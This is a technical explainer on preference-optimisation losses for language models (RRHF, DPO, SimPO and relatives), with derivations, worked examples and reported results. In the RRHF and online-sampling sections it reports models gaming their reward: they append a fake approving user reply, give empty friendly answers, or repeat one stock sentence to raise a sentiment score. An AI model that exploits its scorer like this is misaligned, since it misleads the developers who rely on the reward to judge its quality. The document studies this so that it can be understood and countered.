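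Yuan and colleagues also used RRHF to train a general chatbot, Wombat. They collected five responses to each of Alpaca's training prompts: two from ChatGPT and one each from text-davinci-003 (an earlier OpenAI model), LLaMA and Alpaca. ChatGPT rated each response from 1 to 5 for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and the sum of these ratings determined the ranking. On an 80-question test, Wombat scored 612 against 574 for an Alpaca trained by SFT on ChatGPT's answers. But Wombat started from an already fine-tuned Alpaca and learned from more responses to each prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rank loss. Compared directly with ChatGPT, Wombat scored 548 against 669.

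### Learning from the best of several samples

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simple way to get better replies from a model without training it. You generate $n$ replies, score them all and keep the best. With four samples from Alpaca, this gave a reward of −0.97. Yuan and colleagues claim that RRHF trains a model to produce replies of about this quality in one attempt, which avoids generating extra replies each time someone uses the model.

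The paper's evidence is that the trained model's average reward was close to the average reward of the best response to each training prompt. The table shows this for Alpaca trained on different sets of responses. In the later rounds, the new responses came from the previous round's model.

| Training responses | Average of all | Average of the best per prompt | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dataset replies | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
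| Four samples from Alpaca | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| All six, first round | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| All six, second round | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| All six, third round | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

Training on a ready-made preference dataset can make a model worse. In the first row, all three starting models ended at −1.31 after training on only the dataset's two replies. This was an improvement for LLaMA, but Alpaca got worse because its own replies already scored higher than the preferred ones. RRHF's SFT term trains the model to copy the best response in the set, so how good that response is matters more than how much better it is than the others.

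The rank loss contributes something beyond copying, since the reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14 when Yuan and colleagues removed that loss from one version of the method.

The gap between the trained model's reward and that of the best sampled responses grows from 0.07 after the first round to 0.19 after the second and 0.29 after the third. Part of this growth comes from how Yuan and colleagues measured the reward. The models had learned to continue the dialogue after their own reply with an approving answer from the user, which raised the reward. Yuan and colleagues cut this extra text when they scored test replies but left it in the training samples. Without the cut, the trained model's reward stayed close to that of the best samples. So a growing share of what RRHF copied was text that exploited the scorer.

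The improvement left after the cut was small, from −1.02 to −0.96 and then −0.94. Human judges preferred the second-round model to the first-round model in 10 of 100 comparisons and called the other 90 ties.

### Sampling while the model trains

The friendly but empty replies described earlier came from online sampling, which draws new samples during training. As the reward increased to 0.34, perplexity rose to 63.78, compared with 14.34 for Alpaca before training.

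Yuan and colleagues restored sensible text with a KL penalty, which lowers a response's rating as its log-ratio (its log-probability under the current model minus that under the reference model) grows:

$$\tilde r = r-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.01, a stock reply whose log-probability has risen by 100 since the start loses one point of reward. The RRHF loss uses only the order of the ratings, so the penalty has an effect only when it changes that order. It still brought perplexity back to 19.76, with a reward of −0.86, which is better than the reward from PPO or from RRHF with samples drawn in advance.

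The penalty brings back much of what RRHF had avoided. The developer has to keep a reference model in memory and tune $\beta$, and training took about 30 hours instead of four to six. (Drawing the samples in advance takes another four to six hours, so the real difference is smaller.)

Perplexity doesn't always reveal this kind of failure. In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Online sampling without a KL penalty raised the sentiment score to 0.990, compared with 0.539 after SFT, while perplexity was 32.08, the same as for RRHF with fixed samples. The model had learned to end different reviews with the same sentence recommending the film, and because that sentence is fluent, repeating it doesn't raise perplexity. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the sentiment score was 0.635.

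### Weighting pairs by the difference in quality

The original rank loss gives the same weight to a pair of nearly equal quality as to a pair with an obvious winner. This is wasteful when the ratings are noisy, because pairs with close ratings are the most likely to be in the wrong order. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) address this in *Learning from Saturated Data* with score-weighted RRHF (σ-RRHF). They wanted to train on problems that a model already solves every time, so they had to rank correct solutions by quality. Their ratings came either from pairwise comparisons by a language model or from how concentrated the model's own token predictions were.

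Their loss multiplies each pair's penalty by a logistic function of the difference in ratings:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\sigma}_{\text{rank}}=\sum_{r_i>r_j}\sigma(r_i-r_j)\max(0,\;s_j-s_i),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A pair with almost equal ratings gets a weight of about 0.5, and a pair with very different ratings gets a weight close to 1. The margin is still zero, so a correctly ordered pair contributes no gradient. The weighting scales the gradient from misordered pairs but, unlike BRIO's margin, doesn't change how far ahead the better response has to be.

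Hiss and colleagues also multiply the whole rank loss by a weight $\lambda$, which they set to 0.1 in several experiments, compared with 1 in the original RRHF.

The effect of the logistic weighting depends on the scale of the ratings. When a language model compares the solutions in pairs, each solution's rating is the share of comparisons it wins. Ratings then differ by at most 1, so the weights range only from 0.5 to 0.73. In the three-response example, win shares of 1, 0.5 and 0 reduce the rank loss from 1.2 to 0.81, and the pushes on the middle response still cancel. Ratings based on the token predictions can differ by much more and so can produce more varied weights. The method improved accuracy on simple arithmetic, but its results elsewhere depended heavily on how good the ratings were.

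## DPO and what its reference model changes

Unlike RRHF, DPO scores a response by how much its log-probability has changed since training began, measured against a frozen reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derived this score by solving the usual reinforcement-learning objective exactly and rewriting the solution as a loss on preference pairs.

### Deriving the loss

Suppose a reward function $r(x,y)$ gives every response a number for its quality. Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

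$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty equal to $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. This divergence is the average log-ratio over the model's own responses, and it is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Without the penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-reward response, and training could lead the model to produce kinds of text where the reward function is unreliable.

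Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they combine. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. Training can't change $Z(x)$, which depends only on the reference model and the reward. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

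In the blue-sky example, let both correct answers have a reward of 1 and the other two responses a reward of 0. With $\beta=0.5$, the formula multiplies the probability of each correct answer by about 7.4 and then rescales all four probabilities to sum to one. The result is 0.21 for the gold answer, 0.62 for the other correct answer, 0.14 for the fluent wrong answer and 0.03 for the nonsense. The chance of a correct answer rises from 40% to 83%, or to 64% with a stronger penalty of $\beta=1$. In both cases the other correct answer is still three times as probable as the gold one, as it was under the reference model, because their rewards are equal.

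For a real model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is out of the question. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

They then needed a link between rewards and people's choices. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that a person picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With $\rho(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response, the loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is

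$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w)-\beta\rho(y_l)\big).$$

Minimising this loss makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. For rankings of more than two responses, the Plackett–Luce model replaces Bradley–Terry and $Z(x)$ cancels in the same way, so DPO can also learn from ranked lists like those RRHF uses.

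Rafailov and colleagues tested the derivation on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. The model, GPT-2-large, is small by current standards, but this is one of the few settings where researchers can measure both the true reward and the KL divergence.

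### The gradient and its shrinking weight

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_l)-\beta\rho(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The bracket pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, with equal strength. The factor in front of it, $\sigma(\beta\rho(y_l)-\beta\rho(y_w))$, is a weight that depends on how far training has separated the two log-ratios. At the start both log-ratios are zero, so every pair has a loss of $\log 2\approx0.693$ and a weight of 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls to 0.27 when the preferred response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected response's by 10, to 0.12 at 20 and to 0.05 at 30. If the rejected response's log-ratio pulls ahead instead, the weight rises towards 1.

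(An appendix to the DPO paper has the two responses the wrong way round inside the weight, which would make the push grow as the model learns the pair. The formula in the main text is correct.)

When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version of the loss without the weight, which raised the probability of one response and lowered that of the other, the model could degenerate into meaningless text. That version keeps lowering the probability of a response even when it is already very improbable, which gains nothing.

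### A separate margin for every pair

Grouping the terms by model instead of by response gives the same loss in another form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-m_{\text{ref}}\big]\Big),$$

$$m_{\text{ref}}=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x).$$

The first difference is the preferred response's current lead, and $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the lead it had in the reference model. So $m_{\text{ref}}$ plays the part of a margin, with a different value for each pair and no change during training. RRHF's margin is zero for every pair. (The DPO loss never quite reaches zero, so $m_{\text{ref}}$ marks the lead at which the loss is 0.693 and the weight is 0.5, where a margin in RRHF or BRIO marks the lead at which the push stops.)

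If the reference model already puts the preferred response ahead by 15, the DPO loss falls below 0.693 only once the lead exceeds 15. If the preferred response starts 30 behind, the loss is already below 0.693 when it is 20 behind. DPO therefore requires the largest lead where the reference model gave the preferred response its largest lead, regardless of how much the two responses differ in quality. BRIO's margin instead grows with the difference in rank.

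A response can have a low log-probability because it is long or contains an unusual name, neither of which makes it worse. These features also lower its log-probability under the reference model, so subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes much of their effect. A loss with a zero margin doesn't correct for them, so training may have to make a rare but correct name as predictable as a vague, evasive answer.

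### Two pairs under both losses

In the first pair, the preferred response has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −20, and the rejected one has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −12. In the second pair, both responses have 30 tokens, and the reference model gives the preferred one a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −30. The table shows some possible later values for each pair, with $\beta=0.1$.

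| Pair | Preferred | Rejected | RRHF rank loss | DPO loss | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, at the start | −20 | −12 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| First, later | −22 | −40 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.07 |
| Second, at the start | −60 | −30 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Second, later | −55 | −45 | 0.333 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| Second, level | −50 | −50 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

For the first pair, the average scores are −1.0 and −1.2, so RRHF's rank loss is zero from the start and only its SFT term contributes a gradient. DPO pushes the same pair apart with the strength it starts with for every pair. Later in training, the log-ratios are −2 and −28, a difference of 26, and the loss has fallen by about 90%. The preferred response is now about one-seventh as likely as it was before training, and the loss fell only because the rejected response's likelihood dropped even more.

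For the second pair, DPO's loss has fallen to 0.127, although the rejected response is still the more probable one. The log-ratios are 5 and −15, which is good progress relative to the reference model, so DPO's weight has dropped to less than a quarter of its starting value. RRHF's rank loss still pushes as hard as it did at the start and will do so until the two responses are equally probable. By then, DPO's weight will be under a tenth of its starting value.

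### How well DPO-trained models rank responses

The second pair is an instance of a theorem in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, by Chen, Malladi and colleagues. If the reference model puts the rejected response ahead by $c$, the trained model has the right order exactly when the DPO loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. For the second pair $c$ is 30, so the loss must be at most 0.049. A loss of 0.127 would look excellent on a training chart, but you can't tell from the loss alone whether the order is right.

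Chen and colleagues tested how often this happens by running DPO on the Helpful and Harmless data with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B. For one Pythia run, they divided a sample of 1,000 training pairs by whether the reference model had ranked them correctly. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected less than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order. The loss had fallen mostly because DPO had widened the gap between the preferred and rejected responses in correctly ranked pairs.

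Published DPO models also often fail to rank the preferred response higher. On the Alpaca Farm preference pairs, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly by sequence log-probability and 54% by length-normalised score. Tulu-2-DPO-7B ranked 42% and 53% correctly. The log-probability figures are lower partly because preferred responses are often longer, and longer responses tend to have lower total log-probability.

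Some of this is what the objective prescribes. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y_w$, a model that optimised the DPO objective perfectly would give it a lead of

$$m_{\text{ref}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and three quarters of raters in favour, the lead grows by 11. The second pair needs 30, which perfect training would produce only if more than 95% of raters preferred the better response. The penalty for moving away from the reference model can't explain most of the errors, though it may explain why DPO leaves pairs like this one uncorrected. Chen and colleagues calculated the accuracy that perfect training would give for a range of values of $\beta$, and the median for both published DPO models was 97% or higher. Actual training stops far short of that optimum because the weight on the misranked pairs fades and validation loss starts to rise before training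 reaches it.

It is less clear how much the wrong order matters. Chen and colleagues, who don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, compared it with the win rate. Early in training the two rose together. Once the model had moved far from its starting weights, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. The two measures moved together more closely when the reference model counted for more in the loss. A loss that forced every pair into the right order could therefore still produce a worse model.

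### Stopping, length, memory and tuning

RRHF's rank loss falls to zero once the responses are in order, but DPO's loss keeps pushing the lead higher. Most datasets give a single verdict on each pair, which means $p=1$ in the formula above and makes the optimal lead infinite. The weight shrinks as the lead grows but never reaches zero, so the developer has to decide when to stop training. The win-rate results suggest that test loss alone is a poor guide to that decision and that someone has to read the model's outputs.

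Length also affects the two losses differently. At the start of training the log-ratio is zero for a response of any length, so DPO avoids the bias against long responses that comes from using raw total log-probabilities. But changes add up over tokens. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.1, a 200-token response gains a log-ratio of 20 and a 20-token response gains 2. Raising the token probabilities of a long preferred response is therefore an easy way to lower the loss. The same addition may explain why the pairs that Chen and colleagues found hardest to correct were substantially longer than the easy ones, since differences between two long responses accumulate over more tokens.

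Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability after training. It was 0.82 for a loss that uses total log-probabilities and no reference model, 0.59 for DPO, and 0.34 for their own loss, SimPO, which uses average log-probabilities. The reference model therefore seems to correct part of the length bias.

Dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens deals with the problem more directly and keeps the reference model. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses this version with $\beta=5$. For a 50-token response, this is equivalent to $\beta=0.1$ in the summed version, since 5 divided by 50 is 0.1. For a 500-token response, it is equivalent to only 0.01. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also used the averaged version, with $\beta=5$ for seven of its eight models. It describes the DPO objective as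 inherently length-normalised, which is true of the averaged version but not of the original loss. A value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing whether the log-ratios were summed or averaged over tokens.

DPO runs both the model in training and a reference model on every response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that leaving out the reference saves 70 to 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. The relative saving is smaller than this suggests, because the model in training also needs memory for gradients and optimiser data, which the frozen reference doesn't. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO, which has no reference model, used about 10% less peak memory and took about 20% less time than DPO with Llama-3-8B. With a fixed dataset, the reference log-probabilities never change, so a developer can save memory in DPO by computing them once, storing two numbers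 per pair and unloading the reference model before training. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO can match SimPO's memory use if its code separates the reference model's computation from that of the model in training, although this isn't standard practice.

RRHF has no $\beta$ or margin to tune, though its balance between ranking and copying has to be set carefully. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues reported good results with almost no tuning of $\beta$, but later work found that tuning it could help more. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) concluded that the best penalty was much weaker than the one used for well-known DPO models such as Zephyr and Tulu 2. According to figures from that work given in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), weakening the penalty raised Mistral 7B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.36 to 16.25, and weakening it further lowered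 the score.

The reference model should resemble the model that wrote the responses. When the pairs came from an unknown model, Rafailov and colleagues first ran SFT on the preferred responses and used the resulting model as both the starting point and the reference.

### Limited protection against drift

DPO is derived from an objective that penalises drift from the reference model, averaged over everything the model might write. The DPO loss itself evaluates only the two responses in each pair, and with one fixed verdict per pair it never penalises a wider gap in favour of the preferred response. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* describes any deviation from the reference model as penalised, which is true of the original objective but not of the DPO loss.

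The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the first worked pair, changing the later values from −22 and −40 to −122 and −140 would leave the loss the same, although the model would almost never produce either response. In theory, the requirement that all probabilities sum to one determines what each should be. In practice, the data cover only two of a vast number of possible responses, and the others can gain whatever probability these two lose. DPO's reference model therefore doesn't, by itself, keep preferred responses probable in the way that RRHF's SFT term does.

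DPO does have the fading weight, and a larger $\beta$ makes it fade at a smaller change in the log-ratios, which limits how far any one pair can push the model. Meng and colleagues measured the KL divergence on preferred responses from a held-out set. Raising $\beta$ reduced it for both DPO and SimPO, more sharply for DPO. SimPO's divergence was also fairly small, even though its loss has no reference model. They attribute this to a low learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of large models. They also warn that without a reference a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate, although they saw no collapse with proper tuning.

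### IPO, CPO, SimPO and offset DPO

Several later losses keep some parts of DPO and replace others. The table sets them beside RRHF.

| Method | Reference model | Lead built into the loss | Length | SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | No | Zero | Average | Yes |
| DPO | Yes | The reference's lead | Sum | No |
| IPO | Yes | The reference's lead plus a fixed target | Sum | No |
| Offset DPO | Yes | The reference's lead plus an offset based on quality | Sum | No |
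| CPO | No | Zero | Sum | Yes |
| SimPO | No | A fixed amount per token | Average | No |

IPO (identity preference optimisation) adds the stopping point that DPO lacks. Its loss is the squared distance between the difference in log-ratios and a target of $1/(2\tau)$, where the developer chooses $\tau$. With $\tau=0.1$, the target is 5. In the first worked pair, the difference reached 26. IPO would then reduce it towards 5, whereas DPO would still increase it slowly.

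CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) removes the reference terms from DPO and adds SFT on the preferred response. It closely resembles RRHF, but its loss is smooth instead of cutting off at zero, and it sums token log-probabilities instead of averaging them. Meng and colleagues found that CPO's responses were on average 50% longer than SimPO's.

SimPO also drops the reference model, but it averages over tokens and subtracts a fixed margin $\gamma$:

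$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right).$$

Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5, which correspond to a lead of 0.2 to 0.75 in average log-probability. The margin $\gamma$ increases the weight on pairs where the preferred response scores the same as the rejected one or only slightly higher. The gradient in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives a pair with equal scores a weight of 0.73 when $\gamma$ is 1, compared with 0.5 when $\gamma$ is 0.

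Both the margin and the averaging contributed to SimPO's results. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate for a Mistral model fell from 21.5% to 16.8% without the margin and to 11.9% without the averaging. DPO got 15.1%. A loss based on totals therefore did worse without the reference model than with it, which fits the idea that the reference model had been correcting for length. For a second Mistral model, which already had extensive instruction tuning, removing the margin lowered the win rate by only 1.2 points. Larger margins kept improving the ranking of held-out pairs, but beyond a certain size they lowered the win rate.

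Offset DPO keeps the reference model but also takes into account how much better the preferred response is, which DPO ignores. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) subtract an offset that grows with the difference between the two responses' quality scores, so training pushes a harmful response further below the preferred one than it pushes a clumsy one. With the offset at zero, the loss is ordinary DPO. They compared the methods on film reviews by plotting reward against KL divergence and identifying the runs that no other run beat on both. With 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, all of these runs used the offset, and with 7,500 pairs two thirds did.

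These methods differ in several ways at once, so comparing their scores can't show which change helped. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025), in *RainbowPO*, added the changes to DPO one at a time. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best and worst of five samples per prompt, as rated by a reward model, and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2. The last column gives the average change across four win rates, the length-controlled and raw rates from each of two judge models.

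| Loss | Length-controlled win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.9% | – |
| DPO with a fixed margin | 41.7% | −0.7 |
| DPO with IPO's squared loss | 39.5% | −1.2 |
| DPO with averaged log-ratios | 44.3% | +1.8 |
| Averaged DPO with a fixed margin | 42.8% | −0.5 |
| Averaged DPO with an SFT term | 39.9% | −2.3 |
| Averaged DPO with a mixed reference | 47.5% | +1.6 |

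(The changes in the last three rows are relative to averaged DPO.)

Averaging improved quality and shortened the replies by about 10%. The quality gain is less certain than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues got 43.7% from ordinary DPO after further tuning. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) tested averaging in a different preference loss with a 360-million-parameter model. Averaging raised accuracy on standard benchmarks but didn't significantly improve the AlpacaEval 2 win rate.

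The fixed margin helped SimPO but hurt DPO. Zhao and colleagues propose that this is because SimPO's margin substitutes for a reference model. Subtracting $\gamma$ has the same effect as using an imaginary reference that puts the preferred response ahead by the same amount per token in every pair. DPO already has a reference, so a second, constant one adds no information. This explanation also makes the result compatible with that of Amini and colleagues, whose offset varies with quality and so carries information about each pair.

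### The case for and against a reference model

The strongest evidence against using a reference model is SimPO's performance. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 48.0% after one pass through the data, and DPO had 38.0%. After three passes and further tuning of both, the rates were 48.4% and 43.7%. CPO, which also lacks a reference model, reached 31.9% after one pass, so removing the reference model isn't enough to beat DPO.

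Meng and colleagues argue that DPO's reference model creates a mismatch between training and generation, because the trained model generates text without it. When DPO's log-ratios put a training pair in the right order, the length-normalised scores put it in the wrong order almost half the time. SimPO avoids this by training the length-normalised score directly, as RRHF does. The argument is weaker for ordinary sampling.

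*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* reports that the reference-free losses it tested did not beat DPO when $\beta$ was well chosen. It also proves that removing the reference turns the objective into maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for spreading its probability widely instead of staying near its starting point. That is a questionable default for language, because nearly all possible strings are nonsense and the starting model already gives them low probability.

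The choice of reference model also affects how well DPO works. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports that replacing the usual reference for Mistral 7B with a stronger, compatible model raised the score from 16.25 to 20.25, while an incompatible one, such as Llama 3, gave poorer results. Chen and colleagues make a similar recommendation based on their theorem, because a better reference model ranks fewer pairs in the wrong order to begin with.

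The mixed reference in the last row of the table sets each pair's required lead partly from the real reference model and partly from a fixed margin. Zhao and colleagues found that an intermediate mixture beat either extreme. Its 47.5% win rate is slightly below the 48.4% of their separately tuned SimPO, but it beat SimPO on the other three win rates. Later methods also combine these parts. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) describes α-DPO as adjusting each pair's margin according to how the trained and reference models compare. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines averaged log-ratios with margins based on the strength of the preference.

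## Where the probability goes when a response is made less likely

RRHF and DPO both push down the probability of rejected responses. The probability that a rejected response loses must go to other responses, and neither training objective directly controls which ones. It can go to good answers absent from the training data or to other mistakes.

### One step against the fluent wrong answer

A negative step is an SFT step with its sign reversed, so it lowers the target token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability.

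In the blue-sky example, a negative step of size 1 on the fluent wrong answer lowers that answer's logit by 0.5, raises the other correct answer's logit by 0.3, and raises the logits of the gold answer and the nonsense by 0.1 each. The table compares the result with the earlier SFT step on the gold answer and with a paired step, which makes both changes at once.

| Response | Before | Negative step | SFT step | Paired step |
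|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer | 0.10 | 0.119 | 0.285 | 0.318 |
| Another correct answer | 0.30 | 0.436 | 0.258 | 0.351 |
| Fluent wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.326 | 0.352 | 0.215 |
| Nonsense | 0.10 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.40 | 0.555 | 0.543 | 0.668 |

The fluent wrong answer loses 0.174 of probability in the negative step, and 0.136 of that goes to the other correct answer. Although the step uses only the information that this answer is wrong, it raises the chance of a correct answer slightly more than SFT on the gold answer does. It also makes a correct answer the most probable response, which the SFT step doesn't.

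Now suppose that the answer with probability 0.30 is also wrong, leaving only one correct answer, at 0.10. The negative step still raises the wrong answer to 0.436 and the correct one to 0.119, so the most probable response changes from one wrong answer to another. Whether a negative step helps therefore depends a great deal on which other responses already have high probability.

Repeating the step moves more probability to the other answer, which reaches 0.768 after three negative steps. The gold answer falls to 0.094, below where it started. The push on the rejected answer's logit also grows as that answer's probability falls, from 0.5 at the first step to 0.67 and then 0.85. DPO's shrinking weight counteracts this growth, and RRHF's rank loss stops pushing once the pair is in the right order.

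### Adding the gold answer

The paired step raises the gold answer's logit by 1 and lowers that of the fluent wrong answer by 1. The other two logits don't move. For the other correct answer, the SFT step contributes −0.3 and the negative step +0.3. In general, with $w$ for the preferred response and $l$ for the rejected one, the change in the logit of response $i$ is

$$\big(\mathbb{1}[i=w]-\pi_i\big)-\big(\mathbb{1}[i=l]-\pi_i\big)=\mathbb{1}[i=w]-\mathbb{1}[i=l].$$

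The $\pi_i$ terms, which come from the softmax normalisation, cancel. Responses outside the pair still gain or lose probability, but all by the same factor. Here the factor is 1.17, so the other correct answer stays three times as probable as the nonsense response.

The paired step looks best in the table partly because it combines two steps. With both parts at half strength, the chance of a correct answer is 53.5%, slightly lower than after either single step. This is also the first DPO step with $\beta=1$, since DPO's weight starts at 0.5. Two full SFT steps give 70%, slightly more than the full paired step, so pairing doesn't raise the chance of a correct answer faster in this example. It differs in its effect on the other correct answer, which is outside the pair. Two SFT steps cut that answer's probability to 0.177, while the paired step leaves it at 0.351.

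In a real model, the normalising terms cancel only partially. At the first token where the two responses differ, both pushes act on the same prediction, as in the example. After that token, the preceding text differs between the responses, so the pushes act on different predictions and the terms no longer cancel. The predictions also share parameters, so the logits of responses outside the pair can move.

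### The squeezing effect

A negative step can do damage when the response it targets is already unlikely. Suppose the step of size 1 targets the nonsense instead of the fluent wrong answer. The probability of the nonsense falls from 0.10 to 0.029, but that of the fluent wrong answer rises from 0.50 to 0.597. The gold answer falls to 0.080 and the other correct answer to 0.293, so the chance of a correct answer drops from 40% to 37%.

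This happens because the softmax denominator, the sum of the exponentiated logits, grows by 38%. A response gains probability only if its own logit rises by more than the logarithm of 1.38, or about 0.32. The other correct answer's logit rises by 0.30, so its probability falls slightly, while the fluent wrong answer's logit rises by 0.50, so its probability increases.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a simple softmax classifier, they prove that a negative step always lowers the probability of its target and always raises that of the most probable other output. Among the remaining outputs, probable ones tend to gain probability and improbable ones tend to lose it. The effect is stronger when the distribution has a sharp peak or the target was already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives the intuition that a larger softmax denominator also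 lowers the target's probability, and raising the largest logit is the quickest way to enlarge the denominator. The change then spreads through shared parameters to other responses, depending on how similar they are.

We would expect squeezing in off-policy DPO, because the rejected responses are often improbable under the model being trained. Ren and Sutherland ran off-policy DPO on small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models and tracked the probability of many kinds of response. Preferred responses, rejected responses and rewordings of both all lost probability, and none of the responses they tracked gained any.

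To find out where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most probable next token at each position in the preferred responses. Under DPO, the sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data), faster than SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves, from −130 to −90. DPO had therefore concentrated probability on tokens the model already favored. These top tokens don't necessarily form a sentence the model would write, so the result doesn't show which complete responses became more likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

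They also tested this explanation. If pushing down improbable responses causes the trouble, making those responses more probable beforehand should reduce it. So they ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, and compared the result with the usual pipeline. The table shows how often each judge model favoured the changed pipeline.

| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude 3 as judge |
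|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Fine-tuning on the rejected responses made the model slightly worse at first, as expected, but better after DPO. The probabilities of other responses also fell more slowly. This is decent evidence that squeezing harms quality, although the changed pipeline also used twice as many responses for SFT, and the two judges disagree about the size of the gain.

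*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* reaches a similar diagnosis for vision-language models. It attributes the instability to "easy negatives", pairs on which the loss is already small but the push against the rejected response is still too large. DPO's weight shrinks on these pairs, but often not enough. On this account, the problem is the unregulated negative gradient rather than preference training itself.

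### Cancelling what good and bad responses share

Squeezing concerns responses outside the pair, but rejected responses may also help because of what the two responses in the pair have in common. A good and a bad reply to the same prompt usually share a topic, a format and a fluent style, so SFT on the good one can raise the probability of the bad one too. Training against the bad reply at the same time cancels the shared part of the update and leaves the part that distinguishes the two.

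If two solutions to a mathematics problem start with the same 40 tokens, DPO's upward and downward pushes on those tokens cancel exactly, and the update comes entirely from what follows. RRHF's rank loss averages log-probability over each solution's tokens, so the pushes on the shared opening cancel exactly only when the solutions are equally long. RRHF's SFT term pushes up the opening's probability whatever their lengths.

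Tajwar and colleagues compared DPO with SFT on the preferred responses from the same pairs. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the AlpacaFarm preference data and Mistral 7B on the larger UltraFeedback dataset. In both cases, SFT raised the probability of both the preferred and rejected responses and barely changed the gap between them, while DPO widened the gap. Ren and Sutherland found that rewordings of preferred responses lost probability more slowly than rewordings of rejected ones, which suggests that the contrast between preferred and rejected responses also extends to text outside the training data.

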